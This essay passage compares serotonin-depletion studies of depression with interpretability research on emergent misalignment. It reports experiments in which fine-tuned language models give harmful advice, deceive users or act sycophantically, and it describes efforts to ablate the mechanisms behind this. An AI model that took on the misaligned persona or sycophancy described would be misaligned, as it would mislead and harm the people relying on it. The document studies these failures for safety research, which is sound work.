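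Schildkraut wrote in 1965 that it would be of considerable interest to see whether patients became depressed on drugs that interrupt norepinephrine specifically. As Healy recounts, the clinical data on AMPT did not suggest that it caused or worsened depression. It seemed to help some patients with mania, but it is also a sedative, so this may have had little to do with norepinephrine. Fusaric acid, which lowers norepinephrine without lowering dopamine, seemed to aggravate mania in early trials, although it should have helped if mania came from too much norepinephrine.

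Baron Shopsin and his colleagues gave the two blockers to depressed patients who had improved on antidepressants. In 1975, according to Ban, they reported that AMPT did not cause a relapse in patients successfully treated with imipramine. *Parachlorophenylalanine reversal of tranylcypromine effects in depressed patients* (Shopsin, Friedman and Gershon, 1976) described hospital patients who had improved on tranylcypromine, a monoamine oxidase inhibitor. Their depression returned when the researchers added fairly small doses of PCPA for short periods. PCPA had also reversed the effect of imipramine.

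Shopsin and colleagues concluded that serotonin is probably involved in how both kinds of antidepressant work. Even if they were right about the drugs, it doesn't follow that a lack of serotonin had made the patients ill. Ban says the finding nevertheless supported the drug industry's shift from norepinephrine to serotonin.

### Who relapsed

PCPA can be toxic, so later researchers mostly used tryptophan depletion, which lowers serotonin by withholding the amino acid the brain makes it from. A drink that contains other amino acids but no tryptophan lowers tryptophan in the blood by about 80 percent within a few hours, and the brain then makes less serotonin. In a typical study, each person has this drink on one day and a version with tryptophan on another, without knowing which is which.

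Delgado (2000), in *Depression*, summarises a decade of these experiments by his own group and others. In the first, 14 of 21 patients who had responded to an antidepressant relapsed within five to seven hours of the drink, and none did after the control drink. Those who relapsed said their symptoms were the same as before treatment. About 90 percent of patients who had recovered on an SSRI or a monoamine oxidase inhibitor relapsed, compared with only 20 percent of those on desipramine, which acts mainly on norepinephrine. A second study found the same pattern at lower rates, with 6 of 13 patients relapsing on the SSRI fluoxetine and 1 of 13 on desipramine.

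AMPT produced the opposite pattern. Of 16 patients who had recovered on desipramine, 13 relapsed when they took AMPT, and 1 relapsed on the control, an antihistamine. Among 21 patients on fluoxetine, 4 relapsed on AMPT and 3 on the antihistamine, so the depletion itself probably had almost no effect on them.

Delgado also set out what the monoamine hypothesis predicts for each group:

| Group | Prediction | Serotonin lowered | Catecholamines lowered |
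|---|---|---|---|
| Healthy people | Symptoms with either | No effect | Mild effects in some |
| Depressed, no medication | Some worsening with either | No effect | No effect |
| Recovered on an SSRI | Relapse when serotonin falls | 50–80% relapsed | 20–25% relapsed |
| Recovered on a norepinephrine drug | Relapse when catecholamines fall | 20–25% relapsed | 50–80% relapsed |
| Recovered on mirtazapine, which acts on both | Relapse with either | 50–80% relapsed | 50–80% relapsed |

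The predictions were right about treated patients but wrong about everyone else, and the wrong ones were about the illness rather than the drugs. The group had depleted 43 unmedicated depressed patients of tryptophan and 50 of catecholamines, and their mood hardly changed that day. The day after tryptophan depletion, some felt worse and others felt better.

Shopsin's 1975 result does not fit this pattern neatly. The body turns imipramine into desipramine, so one might have expected AMPT to undo at least part of the benefit, as it did in Delgado's patients. Imipramine's effect on serotonin may have been enough to keep the patients well, but patients on mirtazapine, which also acts on both systems, relapsed when the level of either messenger fell. The studies were all small and their patients took different drugs, which may be enough to explain the disagreement.

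The best support for the hypothesis comes from a group not included in the table, women who had recovered from repeated episodes of depression and no longer took any medication. *Relapse of depression after rapid depletion of tryptophan* (Smith, Fairburn and Cowen, 1997) reports on 15 such women. After the drink without tryptophan, ten of them had temporary but clinically significant symptoms. The women's scores on a standard depression scale rose by 7.3 points on average, compared with 0.15 after the balanced drink. Because they were unmedicated, the result can't be explained as the reversal of a drug's effect.

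Ruhé and colleagues (2007), in *Mood is indirectly related to serotonin, norepinephrine and dopamine levels in humans*, pooled 45 studies of tryptophan depletion and 8 that used a similar drink to lower norepinephrine and dopamine. Neither kind of depletion lowered mood in healthy people, though both lowered it slightly in those with a family history of depression. In recovered patients who took no drugs, tryptophan depletion lowered mood moderately and the other drink had no effect. Ruhé and colleagues conclude that the studies fail to demonstrate a causal relation and probably reveal some people's vulnerability to depression.

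The two sides in the dispute over the 2022 umbrella review interpret this evidence differently. Moncrieff and colleagues question whether the drink reliably lowers serotonin in the brain, and suggest that it might affect mood in other ways, such as through blood vessels or an imbalance of amino acids. That is possible, but these effects would not easily explain why patients on fluoxetine relapsed after the drink while most of those on desipramine did not. Young (2013) reviewed criticisms of the method and concluded that it is useful alongside other techniques. He considers its best-established result to be that low serotonin lowers mood in some people.

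Jauhar and colleagues accuse the umbrella review of playing down a large effect. They cite a fall in mood of 1.9 standard deviations, from eight samples, in what they call "depressed people not taking antidepressants". The figure drops to 1.06 without one outlying sample, and several of the samples came from the same research group. Their description is also misleading, because Jauhar, Cowen and Browning give the same figure for people who had *recovered* from depression. The difference matters because Delgado's group found almost no effect in unmedicated patients who were still depressed.

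Jauhar, Cowen and Browning accept that lowering serotonin is not sufficient to cause depression. The experiments show this only for a partial fall lasting several hours. A shortage lasting months might have a different effect, but researchers could not ethically produce one to test this.

### The revised monoamine theory

The mixed results led the researchers to propose, in *The revised monoamine theory of depression* (1996), that monoamines only modulate other brain systems, which have a more primary role in depression. On this view, a person needs normal monoamine function to recover with the help of a drug or to stay well after an earlier episode, but a fall in monoamines does not cause depression in someone who has never had it.

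Doctors also use SSRIs to treat obsessive-compulsive disorder. When researchers lowered serotonin in patients who had improved on these drugs, the obsessive-compulsive symptoms did not return, but patients who had previously had depressive symptoms became more depressed. So even for a single type of drug, the effect of lowering serotonin depended on the patient's history and on which symptoms the researchers measured.

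Defenders of the old hypothesis would need extra assumptions to reconcile it with these findings. They might say that unmedicated depressed patients already have so little serotonin that losing more makes no difference. But healthy people, who have plenty to lose, don't become depressed either, so defenders would also have to say that healthy brains have reserves or can compensate. Delgado suggests that the fault may instead lie in how the receiving cells respond to monoamines. Changing monoamine levels would then have little effect until treatment had made the cells responsive again, which would also explain why antidepressants take weeks to work.

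The revised theory fits the results better than a simple shortage does, but its authors devised it after seeing those results, and the 1996 summary does not identify the "other" systems. Its main contribution was to separate two claims that the original argument had conflated. Monoamines can be necessary for a treatment to work without being the cause of the illness.

### Removing a persona from a model

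Researchers who study emergent misalignment can remove the suspected cause itself. They can also do it before the problem appears, which has no equivalent in the depletion studies.

Nadaf worked with Qwen2.5-14B-Instruct, an open model with about 14 billion weights. The comparison of reckless and careful speakers described earlier yielded four directions for each of four subjects, one of which was computer code. Each set of four directions, treated as a unit, is called a subspace. The four subspaces overlapped about 657 times as much as random ones would. About 82 percent of what they shared lay outside a similar subspace for writing style, so the contrast involved more than tone. Nadaf chose this target before running the tests and so could not adjust it to suit the results.

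Nadaf then fine-tuned the model on bad advice while removing the subspace from its activations throughout training. Normal fine-tuning produced misaligned answers to 27.7 percent of questions on other subjects. With the subspace removed, the rate was 0.0 percent. Removing a random subspace with the same number of directions gave a rate of 27.5 percent.

Nadaf also ran the opposite experiment, pushing the activations of the original model, which had no bad training, along the subspace. As the push grew stronger, the rate of misaligned answers rose from zero to 0.3, 5.6, 19.8 and then 45.4 percent, while at least 98 percent of the answers stayed coherent. A random push of the same size had no effect. The equivalent result in the depletion studies would have been that lowering serotonin made healthy volunteers depressed, and more so the further it fell.

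Removing the subspace from a model that was already misaligned was much less effective, eliminating only 36 percent of the misalignment, with an uncertainty range of 17 to 52 percent. Nadaf concludes that the model needs the subspace to become misaligned but relies on it for only about a third of the misbehaviour afterwards. Other mechanisms may produce the rest, or this kind of removal may be weaker.

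The 0.0 percent result needs the most caution because the narrow behaviour vanished too. Before the intervention, the model followed its bad training on about 90 percent of questions in the subject it was trained on; afterwards, it did so on none. Nadaf had specified in advance that this figure should fall by no more than five percentage points. If the model never learned to give bad advice in one subject, it had none to carry over to others, and the experiment is little help in explaining why bad advice spreads.

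Nadaf suggests that being a reckless adviser in one subject is itself part of the persona, in which case no intervention could remove one without the other. Alternatively, the removal may have destroyed the model's ability to represent any bad character. Asking the model to write dialogue for a villain would help distinguish these explanations, but Nadaf did not run such a test. The random subspace is also an imperfect control. It had the right number of directions but may have carried less of the model's normal activity, which would make removing it a milder intervention.

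These results all come from one model, in which emergent misalignment is hard to produce. When Nadaf fine-tuned it on insecure code, 1.8 to 5.2 percent of its answers were misaligned. Presenting the same code as educational material gave 4.5 to 8.0 percent, whereas in Betley and colleagues' experiments it removed the effect. The subspace may matter less, or differently, in models where the educational version does remove the effect.

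### Replacing five attention heads

Haseeb and Tahir removed components instead of directions. They fine-tuned three copies of a smaller model, Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct, on harmful medical advice, risky financial advice and recommendations for extreme sports. To find the attention heads that mattered, they copied the output of one head at a time from a misaligned model into the original model and measured how far this moved the activations along the misalignment direction. They ranked 368 heads this way and selected the top five for each model.

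They did not set these heads to zero. While the misaligned model wrote its answers, they replaced the output of each chosen head with what the same head in the original model would have produced from the same text. This undoes what fine-tuning did to the head and leaves its ordinary work intact, so it avoids the abnormal activations that ablation can leave behind. For comparison, they replaced ten random sets of heads from the same layers:

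| Training data | Misaligned answers | After replacing the chosen five | After replacing random heads |
|---|---|---|---|
| Medical | 38.9% | 22.9% | 33.5% |
| Financial | 50.7% | 12.5% | 55.3% |
| Extreme sports | 41.7% | 11.1% | 42.6% |

In all three models, replacing the chosen heads reduced misalignment more than replacing any of ten random sets, and it did not make the answers less coherent. It removed about three-quarters of the misalignment in the financial and sports models. The medical result is weaker than it looks because replacing random heads also lowered the misalignment rate, by about a third as much as replacing the chosen ones.

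Haseeb and Tahir tested each condition on nine prompts, with 16 answers to each. These 144 answers are less informative than answers to 144 different questions would be, and the margin of error is wide. The true reduction in the medical model could be anywhere from about 6 to 27 percentage points. A different nine prompts might also have given a different ranking of the three models.

Even if we accept the results, they do not show that the misbehaviour has a single cause. Between a tenth and a quarter of the answers were still misaligned after the replacement. Fine-tuning had also changed the perceptrons, which Haseeb and Tahir did not replace. They also ranked only the heads in layers before the one where they measured the direction. So the five heads contribute to the misbehaviour, but other parts of the model either contribute as well or can produce it once the five are replaced.

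### Backup mechanisms

A suspected cause can be important even if the problem survives its removal. In the network described earlier, for example, either of two components can turn the output on, so the output can stay on when one of them is removed.

Suppose that a model has two mechanisms, A and B, and that either one is enough to produce a harmful answer. Out of 1,000 prompts, A is active in 400, B in 350, and both in 250. The model fails whenever at least one is active, which is 400 + 350 − 250 = 500 prompts. Interventions would then give these results:

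| Intervention | Harmful answers |
|---|---|
| None | 500 |
| Remove A | 350 |
| Remove B | 400 |
| Remove both | 0 |
| Force A on everywhere | 1,000 |

How important A seems depends on the experiment. Measuring activity shows that A is active in 80 percent of the failures. Removing A prevents 30 percent of them. Forcing A on makes the model fail every time, which may lead a researcher to conclude that A controls the behaviour. All three results are correct. A and B together account for all the failures, but removing each separately prevents only 150 and 100 of them, which suggests that they account for half. In the other 250 failures both are active, so removing just one changes nothing.

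Nadaf's results are similar. Adding the subspace produced a great deal of misbehaviour, while removing it from a misaligned model prevented about a third of the misbehaviour. A second mechanism like B would explain this, but so would adding the subspace more strongly than fine-tuning ever does.

A backup that is normally inactive is even harder to find. Suppose A is active in all 500 failures and B switches on only when A is missing. Removing either one alone still leaves 500 failures, so both look irrelevant.

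In 2023, researchers found something similar in the circuit that GPT-2 small, an early OpenAI model, uses to complete the sentence about Ann, Tom and the key. When they removed the heads that copy the right name forward, called name movers, other heads did more of the copying, and heads that normally make the right name less likely had less effect. In the same year, McGrath and colleagues reported similar compensation between the layers of a larger model, Chinchilla 7B, and named it the Hydra effect, after the monster that grew new heads.

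Rushing and Nanda (2024), in *Explorations of Self-Repair in Language Models*, then studied ordinary text of the kind models are trained on, rather than single tasks. They found compensation for the loss of individual heads in several models, mainly in later layers. It usually makes up for only part of the loss, and the amount varies from head to head. Some of this compensation happens without a backup, because models rescale their activations to a standard size at each layer. When a researcher removes one contribution, the rescaling makes the remaining ones larger.

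*Every Ablation Is a Dose* (2026) argues that much of the apparent repair is opposition that was already present in the intact model. Suppose the name movers add 10 points to the right name, a set of opposing heads subtracts 4, and everything else adds 1, for a total of 7. If the opposing heads respond to the name movers, they will stop subtracting once the name movers are gone. The total then falls to 1, a loss of 6 points instead of 10, though no component has taken over the missing work. The paper found that, in this circuit, all seven heads that it could test and that followed its proposed rule were opposing heads of this kind.

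Researchers "remove" a component of a model by replacing its output, usually with zero or an average. These replacements change the output by different amounts, and some put it outside its normal range. Two researchers who remove the same component in different ways may therefore disagree about how much it matters.

Researchers can still find true backups by removing the main components first. *Conditional Co-Ablation* (2026) tried this on the 144 heads of GPT-2 small, where earlier work had identified three main name movers and eight backups. Ranking the heads by the effect of removing each one from the intact model placed a backup above an ordinary head only about 60 percent of the time, compared with 50 percent by chance. Ranking them by how much *more* each one mattered once the name movers were gone raised the figure to 94 percent. The researchers knew in advance which heads to remove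 first and which backups to look for, which nobody knows for emergent misalignment. But the same search could start from Haseeb and Tahir's five heads, to see whether any others become more important after the replacement.

Training can also create new ways for a model to produce the behaviour when the suspected cause is suppressed. Nadaf describes work by Drake and Eberstadt, who steered a model away from the persona direction during fine-tuning on bad data and found that misalignment rose from 24 to 51 percent. They think training compensated for the steering. In two other studies that Nadaf cites, researchers penalised a model during training for using the suspect directions or features. In one, the model came to represent the trait along other directions, and in the other, misalignment returned on a second pass through the data.

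Brains may also compensate. If healthy people have other ways to keep their mood stable when serotonin falls, their failure to become depressed after tryptophan depletion is weaker evidence against the monoamine hypothesis. But people can explain away any negative result by proposing an unidentified backup. In a model, researchers can look for the backup and remove it too, and the hypothesis fails if they find nothing. To run the same test in people, psychiatrists would need to know which other system to interrupt and have a safe way to do it.

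### Finding a fact and changing it

Even when researchers have correctly located something in a model, they may not know where to intervene, as Peter Hase and colleagues showed in *Does Localization Inform Editing?* (2023). At the time, a popular way to find where a model stores a fact, such as which city the Eiffel Tower is in, was to garble the name "Eiffel Tower" in the model's activations and then restore the correct activations one layer at a time. If restoring a layer brought back the answer "Paris", that layer seemed to hold the fact. Researchers had used such results to decide which weights to edit to make the model give a different city.

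Hase and colleagues found that the edits did not work best at the layers this method picked out. Some layers were generally better to edit than others, but knowing where the method had located a particular fact barely improved predictions of whether the edit would succeed. Researchers could change a fact by editing layers that seemed not to store it. This parallels Ban's complaint about antidepressants, and the point also applies in the other direction, since knowing where a problem arises may not lead to a treatment.

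Nadaf's attempts to repair misaligned models by editing their weights ran into the same difficulty. The activations had revealed a subspace that the model seemed to need in order to become misaligned, and the obvious next step was to delete it from the finished model's weights. Nadaf tried three versions of this:

- The first tried to delete the general tendency to misbehave while keeping the ability to portray a bad character. The portrayals suffered more than the misbehaviour did.
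- The second subtracted the persona's share of the changes that fine-tuning had made to the weights. That share was only 0.3 percent of the total, and subtracting it did not reduce misalignment.
- The third stopped certain weights from writing into the subspace. Nadaf then pushed the edited model's activations along the persona directions to see how easily the misalignment would return. It came back at the same strength of push as in the unedited model, and about 97 percent of the persona subspace had re-formed in the space that the edit was meant to clear.

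Restricting weight changes during training also failed. Nadaf prevented the weights from changing along the subspace while the model learned from bad data, and 26.6 percent of its answers were misaligned, compared with 26.7 percent without the restriction. The model evidently learned to produce the persona's activations through weight changes in other directions.

These failures leave open whether a different edit to the weights could work. All three repairs used the same simple method to translate activation directions into weight directions, and Nadaf found that the resulting directions overlapped with those that mattered for misalignment about as much as expected by chance. Most of the concentrated change from fine-tuning lay in a different set of weight directions. Nadaf restricted these during training, which had a modest effect, but never edited them afterwards. Nadaf also judged the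 repairs by the probabilities the model assigned to prewritten good and bad answers, not by the answers it generated.

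## Whether depression or misalignment is one condition

If depression has several causes, a study that treats all patients alike could easily miss one of them. Suppose a serotonin shortage caused a quarter of cases, and those patients had serotonin levels 0.8 standard deviations below normal. The average for all patients would be only 0.2 standard deviations below normal. Researchers would need about 400 patients and 400 healthy people to have a good chance of detecting that difference, far more than took part in the 2023 study of serotonin release.

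The same problem could arise with language models. If training on insecure code and training on bad medical advice make models misbehave through different mechanisms, removing one mechanism will fix only some misaligned models.

### How much patients have in common

A diagnosis of depression requires only five of nine symptoms, so two patients who share it can differ greatly. One patient may feel sad, lose weight, sleep too little, pace and feel worthless. Another may lose interest in everything, sleep too much, lack energy, have trouble concentrating and think about death. Both qualify, though the only symptom they share is a sleep problem, and their sleep problems are opposite.

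If each symptom is either present or absent, the rule allows 227 combinations. *Identifying depression subtypes and investigating their consistency and transitions* (2025) gives the number as 1,497, which is the total if four of the nine symptoms each have two versions, such as sleeping too little and sleeping too much.

Many of these combinations occur in practice. In *Depression is not a consistent syndrome* (2015), Eiko Fried and Randolph Nesse found 1,030 different symptom profiles among 3,703 outpatients starting treatment in STAR\*D, a large American trial of antidepressants. Of these profiles, 864 each occurred in five patients or fewer, including 501 that occurred in only one. According to *Problematic assumptions have slowed down depression research* (2015), the most common profile accounted for 1.8 percent of the patients, or about 67 people.

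Most studies of depression add up each patient's symptoms and analyse the total, which ignores these differences. Fried and Nesse (2015), in *Depression sum-scores don't add up*, point out that this is valid only if depression is a single condition and every symptom is an equally good sign of its severity. Otherwise, a drug that mainly improves sleep and one that mainly improves mood could lower the total by the same amount and look equivalent.

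A single cause can produce many combinations of symptoms, so the variety of profiles doesn't show that depression is more than one disease, although some psychiatrists conclude that it does. If a disease had one cause and ten possible symptoms, each appearing in half of patients at random, one would expect about 1,000 different profiles among 3,703 patients. That is nearly as many as in STAR\*D, although only about 100 of them would occur in just one patient. The profiles may also have more in common than their number suggests. *Does One Treatment Fit All?* counted 365 combinations among about 900 people with depression around the time of childbirth, but more than 99 percent of them had both depressed mood and a loss of pleasure.

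Grouping patients by symptoms has not produced clearer categories. The manual recognises a "melancholic" form, marked by a profound loss of pleasure, slowed movement and early waking. *Heterogeneity in major depression and its melancholic and atypical specifiers* notes that there appear to be more ways to meet the criteria for this form than for depression itself. Systematic reviews have found no consistent evidence for symptom-based subtypes.

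### Subtypes based on biology

Researchers have therefore tried to divide patients by biological measurements. The best-known attempt, by Drysdale and colleagues in 2017, used scans that show which parts of the brain become active together while a person rests. It had four steps:

1. Measure about 35,000 connections between brain regions in each of 220 patients.
2. Keep the fewer than 200 connections that correlated best with the patients' symptoms.
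3. Find the combinations of these connections that correlated best with combinations of symptoms.
4. Sort the patients into clusters by their scores on the two best combinations.

The result was four "biotypes", which also predicted who would respond to treatment with magnetic pulses. Dinga, Schmaal and colleagues (2019), in *Evaluating the evidence for biotypes of depression*, repeated the procedure on 187 Dutch people with depression, anxiety or both. They too found extremely high correlations between brain connections and symptoms, and the data seemed to fall into three clusters, but neither the correlations nor the clusters were statistically significant.

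Selecting the best 150 connections out of 37,675 makes high correlations easy to get, because some connections will match the symptoms by chance. The original significance test did not account for this selection. Clustering methods will also divide almost any set of patients into groups, even if the patients differ only by degree. The replication does not rule out the four biotypes, because about 30 percent of the Dutch participants were not actively depressed when scanned, whereas the original patients were all in a current episode that had resisted treatment.

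Newer studies have used better checks but disagree about the number of subtypes. *Personalized brain circuit scores identify clinically distinct biotypes in depression and anxiety* (2024) describes six. Neuroscience News reports that the researchers randomly assigned 250 participants to one of three antidepressants or to behavioural therapy. People with an overactive cognitive control circuit did best on the antidepressant venlafaxine, and those with weak connections in the attention circuit did worse in behavioural therapy than other participants. The researchers urge caution because this was the first demonstration of their method.

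*Functional connectivity–based classification and subtyping of major depression for precision mental health* (2026) finds three subtypes of depression in each of two datasets. *Brain contrastive modeling reveals depression subtypes with distinct treatment response and progression* (2026) finds two, and checks its findings in five further datasets. *Towards precision psychiatry* (Ma, Nie and colleagues, 2025) uses metabolic measurements instead of brain scans. It identifies three subtypes among participants in UK Biobank, a large British health study, and validates them in another British study.

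Checking subtypes in independent groups of patients is a real improvement, and *Generalizable stratification based on thalamosomatomotor function* says that few studies have shown their subtypes to be reproducible in this way. But finding the same groups twice with the same method doesn't show that they are separate conditions. If researchers divided people into those above and below average height, they could repeat the division in any country, though height varies continuously. *Molecular Mechanisms Explaining Neuroanatomical Subtypes in Major Depressive Disorder* (2025) found two anatomical subtypes, and 86 percent of patients stayed in the same group when the researchers left out one scanning site at a time. For the same reason, this is only modest support for the two subtypes. They would be more convincing if brain scans, blood tests and responses to treatment all sorted patients into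 the same groups.

None of these studies has isolated a group whose depression comes from a lack of serotonin. *Heterogeneity of brain functional connectivity, transcriptome, and neurotransmitter profiles* divided 829 patients into a group with unusually weak connections and a group with unusually strong ones. In both groups, the pattern of abnormal connections was related to where the brain normally has more serotonin receptors or transporters, so the relationship does not identify a "serotonin" subtype.

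The evidence suggests that patients differ biologically in ways their symptoms don't reveal, as *Different brain profiles, same symptoms* (2025) reports. It does not yet support the claim in *Integrating multi-receptor and neuron–glia mechanisms of ketamine's antidepressant action* that depression is "a collection of biologically distinct syndromes". In *From Monoamines to Systems Psychiatry* (2025), Tanaka observes that researchers acknowledge biological differences between patients but rarely take them into account when they design trials.

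### Distance from the training data

Researchers also identify emergent misalignment by its symptoms. They count a model's harmful answers the same way whether the bad training data was code or medical advice.

In *Emergent Misalignment Is Not Magical*, Li, Dai and colleagues (2026) argue that misalignment depends on the training data and that no general "misalignment direction" explains it. They studied six open models with 14 to 32 billion weights. The bad data were insecure code, harmful medical advice, risky financial advice or dangerous sports advice, and the main experiment covered 12 combinations of model and data.

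They first recorded the original model's activations on the training questions and averaged them to find the centre of the data. Then they took 822 questions from a public collection of chatbot conversations, all of which a model could plausibly answer in a harmful way, and measured how far each one lay from that centre:

distance = 1 − cosine similarity

Cosine similarity compares the directions of two lists of numbers. It is 1 if they point the same way, 0 if they are at right angles and −1 if opposite. Another model rated the harmfulness of each of the fine-tuned model's answers from 0 to 100. Li and colleagues sorted the questions by distance, put them into groups of up to 20 and compared the groups' average ratings.

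Answers were more harmful when the questions were closer to the training data. The average rank correlation between distance and harmfulness across the 12 settings was −0.73, where −1 would mean that each group of questions got less harmful answers than every group nearer the centre. In the original models it was only −0.07, so the nearby questions did not simply invite bad answers from any model. *What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?* (2026) similarly found that a model's activations before fine-tuning could predict how well aligned its answers would be afterwards.

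The correlation is across groups of questions, and distance would predict the answer to a single question less well. Li and colleagues also report the best layer for each setting, although they found the same pattern in many other layers. For the three kinds of advice, the nearby questions tended to be more open-ended, which gives a model more room to say something harmful. This was not true of insecure code, so open-endedness cannot explain the whole result.

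Distance did little to predict harmfulness when Li and colleagues changed only the wording of a question. They added random tokens to the end of eight standard questions, which left the meaning largely intact but often changed how harmful the answers were. In the three models they tested, the correlation between distance and harmfulness was between −0.06 and −0.12.

### One misalignment direction or several

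The strongest evidence against a single mechanism comes from comparing directions. In 2025 Soligo and colleagues had reported that models trained on different bad data arrive at nearly the same misalignment direction. Li and colleagues extracted directions from two models, Olmo and Qwen, after training them on a wider range of data:

| Model | Training data compared | Average cosine similarity |
|---|---|---|
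| Olmo | Medical advice and financial advice | +0.77 |
| Olmo | Financial advice and insecure code | +0.18 |
| Olmo | Medical advice and insecure code | −0.04 |
| Qwen | Medical advice and unpopular aesthetic preferences | +0.80 |
| Qwen | Medical advice and the same advice written as code | +0.46 |
| Qwen | Medical advice and aesthetic preferences written as code | −0.12 |

The format of the data seems to matter at least as much as the kind of harm. The aesthetic data, which expressed harmless but odd tastes such as a fondness for out-of-tune recorder solos, produced nearly the same direction as harmful medical advice. Rewriting the same medical advice as computer code reduced the similarity to 0.46. Format also affected behaviour. Li and colleagues found that data written as advice produced more misalignment than the same content written as code, and that changing the format reduced misalignment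 by 52.5 percent on average.

*An Emergent Mirage* traced an apparent cure to the length of the training answers, which is another reason to take such superficial features seriously. It also reports that internal changes that earlier studies linked to emergent misalignment do not consistently accompany the misbehaviour.

Li and colleagues then tested whether a direction from one model would work as a remedy in another. They ablated two directions, one at a time, from a version of Olmo trained on bad medical advice:

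| Direction removed | Misaligned answers |
|---|---|
| None | 4.48% |
| The medical model's own direction | 1.30% |
| The insecure-code model's direction | 15.28% |

If all emergent misalignment depended on one direction, both ablations should have helped. But the second result is also strange if the two directions are unrelated, because removing an irrelevant direction should do very little. The insecure-code direction may include something that normally restrains the medical model, or the ablation may have disturbed the model more generally. Ablating random directions would help distinguish these possibilities. The experiment also used only one pair of datasets, in a model that was not very misaligned to begin with.

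Several other results favour a shared mechanism, but most of them come from models trained on advice. Haseeb and Tahir found shared attention heads in three models, all trained on bad advice. Nadaf found that fine-tuning on medical, financial and sports advice shifted the activations of three models in similar directions (a similarity of 0.90, against 0.11 for random changes). Both studies also used smaller models than the two from which Li and colleagues extracted directions.

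These findings are compatible with Li and colleagues' results. Models trained on different kinds of bad advice probably share much of their mechanism, while models trained on insecure code may not. Nadaf's persona subspace also covered code, but it came from the original model, not from one trained on insecure code. The best evidence that code and advice share something is the "toxic persona" feature that Wang and colleagues found in GPT-4o, but they studied a different model with a different method.

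The choice of measure could also explain part of the disagreement. Suppose that training on advice changes the activations by (1, 3, 0) and training on code changes them by (1, 0, 3). The first number, which is the same in both, might cause the harmful answers, while the others reflect the style of each dataset. The cosine similarity is only 0.1 because the style differences are larger than the shared part. A sparse autoencoder might find the shared part, which a comparison of whole directions would miss. So two changes can have a similarity near zero and still share a cause.

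Li and colleagues also use distance to argue against the idea that emergent misalignment is an evil persona. They compared fine-tuned models with models that were only told to be evil. On average, distance predicted harmful answers in the fine-tuned models (−0.75) but not in the instructed ones (−0.08). Olmo was a large exception, with almost the same figure in both cases (−0.65 and −0.66). Even a clear difference would not rule out a persona, because fine-tuning might teach a model to play a bad character mainly in situations that resemble its training, while an instruction to be evil applies to every question.

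### Different kinds of misbehaviour

Misaligned models, like depressed patients, can have the same total score and different symptoms. Domingues, Akhtar and colleagues (2026), in *Not All Misalignment Is Alike*, fine-tuned eight models on each of 13 datasets and measured eight kinds of misbehaviour, including deception, discrimination, sycophancy and dangerous advice. They expressed each change as a share of the room left for the model to get worse:

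change = (rate after − rate before) ÷ (1 − rate before)

If a model deceived users in 50 percent of its answers before fine-tuning and 70 percent afterwards, the change would be 0.2 ÷ 0.5, or 0.4.

The usual measure, the share of misaligned answers to eight standard questions, tracked the overall amount of change well but often didn't show which behaviours had changed. Domingues and colleagues found 1,317 pairs of fine-tuned models with identical scores on the standard questions. In 68 percent of these pairs, the two models differed by more than 0.2 on at least one kind of misbehaviour. Models fine-tuned on insecure code averaged zero on the standard questions, yet their discrimination increased by 0.18. The differences were smaller among the most misaligned models, perhaps because they did badly on almost everything.

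These profiles reveal the number of causes no better than symptom profiles do in depression. The same mechanism might cause deception in one model and dangerous advice in another, depending on what each had already learned. Domingues and colleagues also fine-tuned each model only once on each dataset, so some of the differences may come from chance variation between training runs.

### Training a model against its beliefs

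Bad character may not be the only cause of emergent misalignment. In *Knowingly Wrong*, Villegas-Suarez, Freire and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned Qwen3.6-27B on wrong but harmless answers about mathematics, trivia, cooking and sports. They sorted the answers into five levels of wrongness. An answer at the mildest level might put the Eiffel Tower in Madrid, and one at the highest might have it floating in the Gulf of Mexico.

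The lower the probability the model had assigned to the wrong answers before it was trained on them, the more misaligned it became. When the training data contained mathematical errors, the rate of misaligned answers to unrelated questions rose from 4 percent with the mildest errors to over 60 percent with the worst. The fine-tuned model gave wrong answers when it wrote freely, but it still assigned higher probabilities to the correct answers in multiple-choice tests. Villegas-Suarez and colleagues suggest that this inconsistency causes the misalignment.

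To test the idea more closely, they trained separate copies of the model on false versions of 12 recent news events, using two kinds of example for each. For the first kind, they told a model to assert the false claim and never admit that it was false. For the second, they described a world in which the claim was true. They removed these instructions before training and kept only the questions and answers. Both kinds of training made the model state the false claim, but the second made it believe the claim more, as measured by a probe for truthfulness. The second also caused less misalignment for 11 of the 12 events. Among models trained on the first kind, misalignment correlated with how strongly they still believed the truth (0.96 on one set of test questions and 0.77 on another).

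This is good evidence that the content of the training data is not all that matters. Content filters flagged almost none of the false examples, and persona vectors did not predict which kind of example would do more damage. It is weaker evidence that inconsistent beliefs are the cause, because the two kinds of example also differed in wording, enough for a simple classifier to separate them by vocabulary. Nobody changed the model's belief while keeping the training text the same. The results also cover only two model families, Qwen and Gemma, and one fine-tuning method.

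Even if Villegas-Suarez and colleagues are right, inconsistent beliefs could be another trigger for the same mechanism. A speaker who repeatedly says things they know to be false is a liar, so the persona selection model would also predict misalignment. The persona vectors for dishonesty, overconfidence and Machiavellianism rose after training on the wrong answers. However, Su and colleagues found that training on wrong advice produced almost no misalignment. The advice may have been more believable to their models, but the researchers did not measure this, and the two results remain hard to reconcile.

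### Dividing sycophancy

*Sycophancy Is Not One Thing* (Vennemeyer, Duong and colleagues, 2025) divides sycophancy further, comparing three behaviours: agreeing with a user who is wrong (for example, one who says that 18 − 12 is 5), agreeing with a user who is right, and praising the user. The researchers included only questions that the model answered correctly when the user expressed no opinion, so that they would not mistake ignorance for sycophancy.

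They computed a difference-in-means direction for each behaviour at every layer of Qwen3-30B. In the early layers, the directions for the two kinds of agreement were almost identical, with a cosine similarity of about 0.99. By layer 25 the similarity had fallen to about 0.07. The direction for praise was nearly unrelated to both at every layer. Steering the model along any one of the three directions strongly changed the corresponding behaviour and had little effect on the other two. Two smaller models gave similar results.

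The separation of the two kinds of agreement is the more surprising finding, because the answers can look exactly alike. It implies that the model represents whether the user is right even when it goes along with a mistake. The finding about praise is less informative. The researchers themselves added the praise to the answers, so the direction may represent flattering words more than a tendency to flatter.

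Two behaviours can be controlled separately and still share a cause. A doctor can bring down a fever without stopping a cough, even when one infection causes both. Similarly, training a model to please its users might produce both agreement and praise, which later layers handle separately. *Sycophantic Praise* (2026) treats explicit praise and subtler forms of validation as expressions of the same tendency to flatter and affirm users. *Gotta Catch them all* (2026) proposes three modes of sycophancy, including one that preserves harmony and another that seeks social reward, but presents them as hypotheses to test. Vennemeyer and colleagues claim only that sycophancy is not a single, unified mechanism, and their evidence supports that claim.

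Refusal has had a similar history, since researchers once described it as resting on one direction and it now appears to involve several.

### Heterogeneity as an excuse

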